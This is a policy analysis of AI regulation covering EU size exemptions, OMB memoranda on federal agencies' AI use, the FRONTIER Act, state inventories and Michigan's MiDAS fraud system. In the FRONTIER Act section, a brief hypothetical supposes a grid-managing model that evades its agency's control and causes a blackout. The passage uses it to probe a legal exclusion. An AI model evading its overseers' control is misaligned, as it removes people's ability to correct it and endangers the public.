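Chatbot laws mostly apply to small companies too. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots has no size test. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers general-purpose conversational services that companies offer to the public. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, operators of these services must estimate users' ages, protect minors, respond to crises and report every year. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to scale the annual report to the operator's size, which would reduce the reporting duty for smaller operators without changing the protections for users.

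### Easier terms in the EU

The EU's AI Act rarely exempts a company for being small. A start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider of a high-risk system and must meet the same requirements on accuracy, data and human oversight as a multinational. To make compliance easier, the Act lets the start-up submit simplified technical documentation, gives it priority access to "sandboxes" where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and lowers its fees for official assessments.

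These terms are for small and medium-sized enterprises, which under the EU's definition have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For companies of every size, it also postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and lending until December 2027.

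Fines differ more sharply. For the most serious breaches, the Act caps fines at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small company with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €700,000. Under the rule for large companies, its maximum would be €35 million.

### A ban that applies at any size

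Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban, another part of the Digital Omnibus, also covers AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. It has no threshold for staff, revenue, users or compute.

A size test would have undermined it, because most of these businesses appear to be small. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudification websites. Together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month, or about 218,000 each, well below California's threshold of one million. Indicator estimated that such sites might be earning up to $36 million a year in total. Even if one company had owned them all, its turnover would have been below the EU's ceiling for a medium-sized enterprise and about 7 percent of the $500 million that makes a frontier developer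 "large" in California.

Those figures are estimates about businesses that hide their owners, and the average includes some big sites. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular sites, which together had more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the complaint. That averages about two million visits a month per site, so some probably had more than a million visitors.

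Large companies can cause the same harm, and faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. A rule limited to dedicated apps or small operators would not have covered Grok.

The lower fines for small companies are poorly suited to this ban. An app company with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000, even though its whole business is illegal. Read literally, the rule would set the maximum at zero for a company with no turnover in the previous year. Authorities can also order a banned system off the market, which probably matters more than the fine to the person shown in the image.

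### Do rules cost small firms more?

The case for exempting small companies is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A lawyer charges about the same to explain a statute whether a firm will make 50 decisions under it or 50,000. A 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, and its partners estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the AI Act's high-risk rules. That is 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns €2 million, and less than 0.2 percent for one that earns €200 million.

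Those are forecasts, so studies of older rules are better evidence. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) examines the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. It compares companies that were more and less exposed to the law through sales to the EU, using data from 61 countries and 34 industries. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8 percent on average and their sales by about 2 percent. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies showed no significant loss. Fixed costs would produce this pattern, although some of the loss may have come from data that firms could no longer use.

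Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured spending more directly in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They combined records of the jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of the tasks in each job to calculate the share of the wage bill spent on complying with regulation. The share averaged 1.34 percent, rising with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then declining.

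The smallest firms may spend less because laws already exempt them or because inspectors seldom visit, so the finding does not prove that they could easily bear a heavier burden. It suggests that the heaviest burden can fall on medium-sized firms, which a cut-off at 50 employees does not help. The EU therefore had some reason to extend its relief to companies with up to 750 employees.

The cost argument for exempting small firms is also stronger for some duties than for others. A risk programme costs about the same however many people a firm screens, while the cost of notices and explanations rises with the number of applicants. Colorado's 2024 exemption roughly followed this distinction, removing the requirements for a risk programme and assessments but keeping the firm's duties to each applicant.

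### The loss to the person affected

In *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado Senate Democrats support the state's new law by arguing that someone who loses a home, a job or health care because of automated technology deserves to know the criteria and to have a chance to correct mistakes. That argument applies regardless of how many people a landlord employs.

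Exempting employers with fewer than 50 employees would leave a large share of job applicants with less protection. Such firms make up well over 90 percent of American employers and together employ roughly a quarter of private-sector workers. One argument for exempting them is that each makes fewer decisions than a large firm and so does less harm in total, but that doesn't account for how many of them there are.

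Small firms also tend to buy the same software. Suppose 500 letting agencies use one screening tool, each with 100 applicants a year, and the tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of them. That makes 1,000 wrong rejections, but only two at each agency. An agency could not tell from two cases whether the tool was biased, and an annual impact assessment would not help much. The vendor could find out by testing the tool on all 50,000 applications.

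This is a good reason to spare small deployers the testing, as long as someone requires the vendor to do it. The 2024 Act required a developer to warn the attorney general and its customers within 90 days of learning that its system had likely discriminated. The 2026 law requires developers to disclose "known" risks and limitations to their customers, but does not require them to test for any. The Colorado Department of Law has asked whether its rules should at least require developers to disclose when they have done no testing.

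## What do rules on federal agencies' use of AI leave out?

Colorado's new law applies to employers and landlords of any size, but federal agencies that use AI to decide on benefits, visas or jobs follow rules from the White House. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it. In December 2025 OMB added a third, M-26-04, on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

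Whether M-25-21 applies depends on who uses an AI system and what they use it for, regardless of training compute, company revenue or how simple the system is. The memorandum can therefore cover a small statistical model that flags suspicious benefit claims, although no frontier law would. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, even if that software rejects many claims.

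*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-review article, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures agencies can follow. They are also easy to replace. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was barely a year old.

### How a use becomes high-impact

Agencies owe the strictest duties only for high-impact AI. To qualify, an AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something the memorandum protects. The protected interests include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit or critical government services.

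M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments, benefit decisions and federal hiring. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. But the list covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency could argue that a tool that only advises is not on the list and needs no written explanation.

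Coverage therefore depends largely on the words "principal basis", which OMB does not use consistently. A footnote in M-25-22 describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision. This wording is narrower, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which guides federal hiring, told agencies that most AI used in recruitment is not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), OPM reasoned that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. OPM applied this reasoning to tools that evaluate individual applicants. OPM's chief information officer wrote that agencies had too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was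 high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them can strongly affect who gets the job, even if an official makes the final choice. Colorado's test, whether a system "materially influences" a decision, would be more likely to cover such a tool.

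Suppose an agency's software scores 1,000 job applications. An official reads the 50 highest-scoring applications, checks the software's reasoning and decides whom to interview. OPM's argument works for those 50 applicants. Nobody reviewed the other 950 applications, so the score looks like a principal basis for rejecting them, and the use should count as high-impact. An agency that considered only how it chose the interviewees would overlook those rejections.

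### What an agency must do, and when it can avoid it

M-25-21 requires seven practices for high-impact AI. Before using a system, the agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. It must also offer people a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and take feedback from users and the public.

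Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. An agency that doesn't comply must safely stop using the AI, but M-25-21 sets no fine and leaves the agency to shut down its own system. OMB can ask for the documentation. The memorandum expressly creates no rights for the public, so a person who loses a benefit because of an untested system can't sue under it and would have to rely on other law.

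M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow those practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The memo does not define "limited", so a year-long trial on 20,000 claimants might qualify.

The chief AI officer can also waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. The officer cannot delegate these decisions and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. However, the same officer is responsible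 for promoting AI in the agency, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has given its chief AI officer a broader waiver power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer can grant waivers of unlimited length without telling Congress or the public, and without a separate check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff.

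A DHS waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices. The surveillance ban has less protection, because M-25-21 has no list of banned uses for DHS to follow. This matters in practice for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, which in September awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency told Wilkinson that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

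### Who and what is outside

The memoranda bind the federal executive branch, including independent regulators. They do not bind Congress, the federal courts, or state and local bodies. M-25-21 therefore does not bind the judges who make bail and sentencing decisions, even though it lists tools for those decisions as presumptively high-impact. The memoranda also do not bind government-owned facilities that contractors run, such as the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, although M-25-21 may still cover AI that these facilities develop or use on an agency's behalf.

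| Use of AI | Minimum practices in M-25-21, if high-impact | Purchasing rules in M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits agency screens claims | Yes | Yes, if it buys the system |
| The Pentagon screens applicants for ordinary office jobs | Yes | Yes, if it buys the system |
| An agency runs a certified pilot | Where practicable | Yes, if it buys the system |
| A scientist does research that is not meant to produce an AI tool for the agency | No | No |
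| An intelligence agency uses AI for any purpose | No | No |
| Any agency uses AI as part of a national security system | No | No |
| A bank or a city uses the same product as a federal agency | No | No |

The last row shows the largest exclusion. Under the memoranda, a federal agency that uses face recognition to identify suspects must test the software and assess its effects on civil rights, but a shopping centre that uses the same software to identify suspected shoplifters has neither duty, even if the software makes the same mistakes.

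M-25-22 also leaves out common commercial products with built-in AI. A word processor that suggests text is exempt if it has substantial other uses, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI probably isn't. This spares agencies a review of every office program, but a vendor can add a much more powerful assistant to a familiar product after the agency has bought it. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to notify them of new AI features, but does not make this mandatory.

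### National security systems

The National Law Review describes national security systems as those that process classified information, involve intelligence activities or military command, or are critical to military or intelligence missions. The exclusion applies to the system, so it can cover AI at a civilian department. Routine payroll and personnel systems generally are not excluded unless they hold classified information.

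President Trump replaced the rules for AI in these systems on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It rescinded President Biden's NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which presumably includes a public framework from October 2024 that had banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described NSM-25 as outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates".

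NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little because existing law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

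NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a detailed policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should resemble M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so officials could keep all seven practices or very few. A classified annex was due the same day. The Pentagon also had 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons, whose earlier versions are public.

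Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary could learn from a published impact assessment which targets a system recognises and how often it fails. But secrecy also removes ordinary checks. If a classified system wrongly flags someone, that person may never learn that AI was involved, and outside researchers cannot verify the agency's claims about the system's error rate.

### What the inventories show

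Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is about 69 percent more than the fuller 2024 total of 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Government Executive reports a 105 percent increase, from 1,757, which probably overstates the growth. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* notes that the first 2024 list lacked several agencies, including the Departments of Transportation and Education.

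Better reporting may explain part of the rest of the rise. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told the trade publication FedScoop that the rise probably reflected new uses, better reporting "and also NASA", whose list had grown sharply. Most of the uses were still pilots or had not started.

The inventory also exempts the intelligence agencies and does not require the Pentagon to list individual uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so the figure of 3,611 is probably a poor measure of how often staff use ordinary chatbots.

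Federal agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 AI uses (about 12 percent) as high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally. They reported an appeal process for only 16 of the 445. For each required safeguard, about seven in ten agencies gave no information.

A blank entry doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing. The deadline for the minimum practices fell in April 2026, after the year the inventory covers, and some of the 445 systems may not have been in use. M-25-21 also requires appeals only when appropriate. Still, 16 is a small number for a category that includes decisions about benefits, immigration and jobs, and outsiders can't tell from the blanks which agencies are being careful.

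The 12 percent share is also hard to interpret because each agency classifies its own uses. FedScoop found that agencies differed widely in how many high-impact uses they disclosed. An agency that accepts OPM's reading of "principal basis" will report fewer than one that doesn't, even if both use the same tools.

In 2024, under the Biden memorandum, OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 AI uses after agencies said they needed more time for independent evaluations and impact assessments. M-25-21 instead gave every agency a year to comply. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB, but there seems to be no published government-wide total for 2025.

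In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with these inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. That audit predates both the Biden and the Trump memoranda, so it does not show how well agencies report now. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. If the reporting problems persist, they now affect many more uses.

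### How far purchasing rules reach

M-25-22 gives the government some influence over private developers. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed or extended since then. Contracts for high-impact uses must ensure compliance with the minimum practices. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to test a system, or run closely monitored tests themselves. They may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

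Rules on federal agencies' use of AI can benefit a vendor's other customers. A vendor that corrects a bias for a federal agency may make the same correction in the version it sells to banks, because maintaining two versions costs money. It can also easily give other buyers the documentation it writes for the agency.

But M-25-22 does not require this. A vendor can sell the government a separate version, or fix the problem only in the agency's settings. Under M-25-22, contracts cannot stop an agency from sharing the vendor's test results internally, but the memo does not guarantee that the results will reach the public or other customers. A company that never sells to the government can ignore the rules.

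M-25-22 also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own work. If an agency hires a consultancy to review grant applications and the consultancy decides to summarise them with a chatbot, the memorandum would not normally apply. OMB only tells agencies to consider whether to require contractors to disclose such use.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, tried to go further in early 2026 with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would make contractors responsible for the companies that supply their AI. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though the firm had bought access on standard terms it could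 not negotiate.

That draft would also have weakened some developers' safety rules, because it gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode a vendor's own usage policies. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the draft followed a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", and the government then ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology. The government can therefore use its purchasing power to push developers to drop restrictions as well as add them.

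In its June draft, GSA dropped the broad licence and narrowed the clause to large language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version covers contractors who use such models as well as those who supply them, so it might apply to the consultancy's chatbot. But the clause mainly protects government data, and a chatbot that keeps an application confidential can still summarise it badly. GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and scheduled the final language to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

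For national security, NSPM-11 uses contracts mainly to protect the government's control over AI systems. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change, without federal approval, an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers.

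### "Lawful activity of the Federal Government"

A frontier developer that supplies the military still has duties under the frontier laws. However, the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as does California's SB 53. A state has a reason for this exclusion, since the US Constitution limits its power to regulate federal operations. Congress can regulate federal agencies, so that reason doesn't apply to the FRONTIER Act.

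The exclusion affects the duties that depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not exempt the developer or the model. A large developer's safety framework, for instance, would not have to address the danger that a lawful military cyberattack using its model might cause $2 billion in damage to civilian property. The developer could also leave that danger out of its regular risk reports. A company that sells a frontier model to the Pentagon would still have to issue a transparency report. It would also have to report stolen weights or loss of control wherever they occurred, because the bill covers these incidents whether or not they pose a catastrophic risk.

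If a thief steals the model from a government network and uses it to build a weapon, the risk comes from the thief, so the exclusion should not apply. Accidents are harder to classify. Suppose an agency lawfully uses a model to manage part of the power grid, and the model evades the agency's control and causes a blackout. Read broadly, the exclusion covers this risk because it comes from the agency's lawful activity, so the developer never had to assess it. A narrower reading is that the exclusion covers only harm that the government lawfully intends or accepts. The narrower reading makes more sense in a safety law, but the bill's wording allows either.

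The exclusion could also distort how the licensed verification organisations judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill excludes the risks of lawful government activity from this comparison, but not the benefits. For example, a hypothetical model might score 5 for civilian benefits and 4 for military benefits, against 6 for civilian risks and 5 for military risks. In total, the risks would outweigh the benefits by 11 to 9, but with the military risks excluded, the benefits would outweigh the risks by 9 to 6.

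A developer often cannot see how the government uses its model, especially on classified networks, and so cannot assess the danger. This is one defence of the exclusion, but it is also a reason to give the duty to someone who can see that use, such as the agency. For national security systems, the agency's duties depend on the policy and the classified annex that NSPM-11 ordered.

The bill also lets a developer delay publishing its transparency report when it supplies a model in confidence for security reasons. The developer must send the report to the Department of Commerce by the time it supplies the model, and must publish the report once it releases the model without such restrictions. If the developer never releases the model that way, the report can stay secret indefinitely.

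## Which rules govern AI used by state and local governments?

The OMB memoranda apply only to federal agencies, but state and local governments make many of the decisions that affect people most. They decide who gets unemployment benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and they run child protection, schools and most policing. Federal money pays for much of this, including up to 90 percent of the cost of building a state's Medicaid eligibility system and up to 75 percent of the cost of running it. Accepting that money does not make a state agency subject to the memoranda.

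### Which federal duties still apply?

The constitutional guarantee of due process binds states and cities too. Before a government takes away something a person is legally entitled to, it generally has to give notice and a fair chance to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could stop someone's welfare payments. The Court later held that how much process is required depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and what extra safeguards would cost. That test suits automated decisions because it includes the error rate, but a court needs evidence of that rate, and often there is none until the system has decided thousands of cases.

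Federal civil rights law also forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Bias in software is seldom intentional, so the law's protection depends largely on whether it covers unintended disparities. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over those disparities under this statute, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump told the agencies to make this enforcement a low priority. People can still sue over some unintended effects under other laws, such as employment law.

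Federal grants also come with conditions. A state that takes federal money to run unemployment insurance must use methods reasonably calculated to pay benefits in full when they are due, and must offer a fair hearing to anyone whose claim it denies. The federal government can withhold the money if a state breaks these conditions, but this threat is hard to use because withholding the money would also hurt the people claiming benefits.

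A court can order a state to stop using a harmful system, but someone first has to discover the system and show that it does harm. Most of these duties therefore matter only after people have lost money or services.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a $52 million computer system called MiDAS decide many fraud cases by itself. The system compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the records did not match. If a claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS could make a finding of fraud, require repayment and add a penalty of up to four times the amount. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants no longer checked.

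Some errors came from the way employers report pay. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes employers that reported wages by the quarter, even though the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other five. Spreading the wages evenly over the quarter makes an honest claim look like fraud, because the worker appears to have earned $400 a week while claiming benefits.

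The state began by reviewing more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone, and found an error rate of 93 percent, according to the Associated Press (2017). By August 2017 the agency had finished reviewing all the cases that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
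| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

A reversal did not always mean that the person was entitled to the money. In most of these cases, the agency had overpaid people who had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered to them because the fraud finding brought the penalty. The error rate was much lower when an investigator took part, but at 44 percent it was still very high. The comparison is imperfect because the agency may have sent its investigators a different kind of case.

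Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. That October, the US Department of Labor reminded states that they cannot find someone ineligible on a computer match alone, and must verify the match and let the person respond. When the first error figures came out in 2016, Michigan congressman Sander Levin said that running a fully automated system had violated federal law, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In February 2017, the agency agreed to settle a federal lawsuit by writing its reforms into a binding agreement, and announced the terms in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Later that year, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

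Compensation for the harm itself took longer, partly because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that the claimants could sue under the state constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) describes this as the first time the court had allowed damages for a state constitutional violation when state law offered no other remedy. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the first automatic decisions.

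About 3,200 people shared the settlement, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). That averages $6,250 each before legal fees, and their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. But the automatic fraud findings had affected tens of thousands of people. Only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could qualify, according to Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023). That date was six months before the lawsuit began, and Michigan gives people six months to notify the state of such a claim. Someone whose wages the state first seized in February 2015 could get a refund but no share of the settlement.

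### How California counted no high-risk systems

California passed a law in 2023, AB 302, to find high-risk automated decision systems before they caused harm. It requires the state's technology department to publish a yearly inventory of those that state agencies use or plan to use. For the first inventory, the department asked 204 bodies. None of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

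CalMatters (2025), a news organisation covering state government, pointed to two systems that seemed to contradict this. The corrections department used software called COMPAS to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. At the end of 2020, the unemployment department paused benefits for 1.1 million people after a Thomson Reuters tool scored their claims for fraud, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Legislative staff also estimated that a bill requiring agencies to assess similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to explain if the agencies had none.

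Under the law, an automated decision system uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The system is high-risk if it is used for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

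The word "assist" in California's definition covers scores that an official merely consults, which makes its test broader than the federal "principal basis" test. The word "including" means that the definition's list is incomplete, so a use can be covered without being named. A reoffending score clearly concerns criminal justice. Agencies still had some room to argue about fraud scores, because the definition does not name unemployment benefits and an agency might think that a score only prompts staff to look more closely.

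Self-reporting therefore explains the count of zero better than the definition does. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department did not know which algorithms agencies were using and left the agencies to interpret the law. Reporting a system also took more work than answering "none", because the agency had to describe the personal data the system used and the safeguards against bias. The unemployment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud tool, so its answer may have been correct at the time.

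### What changed in the second survey

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026) lists six high-risk systems in use. The corrections department uses three, including COMPAS. California State University uses two, one to watch students during online exams and one to look for AI-written essays. The unemployment department uses the sixth, a Thomson Reuters fraud tool.

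One of the corrections systems rates prisoners from 1 to 5 on their risk of committing another felony, using their age, sex and criminal record. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community re-entry programmes and means stricter supervision on parole. The department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The county can correct an error in the record, but this does not help a prisoner who thinks the formula gives a conviction too much weight.

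Most of the change was in the reporting. Corrections had used COMPAS for at least ten years, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The technology department said it found more systems this time because it questioned agencies more thoroughly, but it describes interviewing only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. After the interviews, six agencies withdrew seven systems, including a traffic research tool and a camera system with its automated features switched off.

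Those withdrawals look reasonable, and the department agreed with them. But interviews of this kind can only identify systems that agencies listed by mistake, not systems they left out. About 165 agencies reported no systems from the start.

An inventory also does not limit how an agency uses a system. SB 1248 would have barred state employees from relying solely on an automated system to make a decision, but it died in the legislature in May 2026.

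### A bar exam and an AI court clerk

AB 302 exempts the courts, the Legislature, the University of California and most boards, and it does not apply to local governments or school districts. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, is one of the exempt bodies. In April 2025 it disclosed that 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions on its February exam had been written with the help of AI.

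The survey would probably have missed this use even if it had covered the State Bar, because writing an exam question does not produce a score or a recommendation about anyone. A bad question can still affect who becomes a lawyer.

Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, as a clerk would, according to Stocktonia (2026). A judge who signs a drafted order makes a decision with direct legal effect, but the tool will not appear in the state's inventory. However, most of California's roughly 60 courts have adopted their own policies on generative AI.

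### How other states' rules compare

| State | Who is covered | Who is outside | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 302) | State agencies and California State University | Courts, Legislature, University of California, local governments | Agencies classify their own systems; the technology department interviews those that report one |
| Texas (SB 1964) | State agencies and local governments | Some narrow or preparatory tools, in a House committee version | Agencies confirm their own compliance; local governments review their own systems |
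| New York | State agencies; local bodies and public universities for hiring tools | Courts and legislature | Agencies supply the information; the state technology office publishes the AI inventory |
| Connecticut | State agencies; the courts keep their own inventory | Local governments | A central state department assesses agencies' systems for discrimination |
| Vermont | State government | Local governments | A state AI division reviews systems |

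State police normally count as a state agency, but most officers work for cities and counties, and only Texas's rules cover local governments broadly. Some states have separate laws on AI in criminal justice. Virginia forbids using an AI recommendation as the only basis for decisions such as bail and sentencing, and California requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report.

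Texas has the widest coverage of the five but weak checks. Its technology department must write an AI code of ethics that applies to state agencies and local governments. The final text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* also requires local governments to review their "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are those used for consequential decisions, but they must give the state the review only "on request". An earlier version required them to submit it automatically. The state may therefore not know which cities use such systems unless it asks.

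A House committee version of the Texas bill also excluded AI that performs "a preparatory task" for a consequential decision. Under that wording, an agency could argue that a tool ranking benefit claims for investigators needs no review. California's law would cover the same tool because the tool assists the decision.

Universities are a common exception. Texas's second AI act, HB 149, covers private companies as well as government, and a state Senate floor amendment defines "governmental entity" to exclude public universities and hospital districts.

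### New York repealed its safeguards twice

New York adopted stronger protections than California's, but they never took effect. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024, would have barred state agencies from using automated systems for benefits, or for decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, unless a trained person could change the outcome. Agencies would also have had to assess a system's impact before using it.

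An amendment in February 2025 removed both requirements and added a public inventory of AI systems (New York State Senate, 2025). That December, Hochul signed a new act that restored impact assessments and some human review, and extended them to local governments. An amendment in February 2026 repealed them again. Local governments, school districts and public universities now have to list only the automated tools they use for decisions about employees, and only "to the extent feasible" (New York State Senate, 2026).

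Protections for public employees remained in place through all of these changes. An agency may not use AI to displace its staff or take over their existing duties, and the rule now extends to most local governments. In *New York's LOADinG Act*, which traces the four laws, the Manhattan Institute opposes these protections, arguing that they will block useful automation. Its account of the repeals nonetheless matches the bills.

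The job rule could protect claimants indirectly, because an agency whose staff now decide fraud cases could not hand those decisions to AI. But the law's definition of AI excludes "basic automation" and systems that follow fixed rules. MiDAS compared records and applied preset penalties, so a similar system might be exempt from both the job rule and the inventory.

### How many states have binding rules?

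WashU Law's *Government Use of AI* lists 22 laws from 16 states, with entries up to July 2026. At most 15 of those states have binding rules, since Delaware's law only sets up a commission. Several of the other laws are narrow. Idaho's is about schools, North Dakota's is about drones and robots, and Kansas's restricts particular AI platforms.

About nine states have general rules for their agencies' use of AI: California, Connecticut, Kentucky, Maryland, Montana, New Hampshire, New York, Texas and Vermont. Indiana may be a tenth. The rules vary widely in strength. Maryland requires impact assessments and public reporting on high-risk systems, while New York now requires little more than disclosure and job protection. WashU Law's summary still describes New York's repealed requirements as if they applied.

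This count leaves out governors' orders. The Center for Democracy & Technology reviewed orders on government AI from 13 states and the District of Columbia. Such orders can bind agencies without a vote in the legislature, but the next governor can also withdraw them without one.

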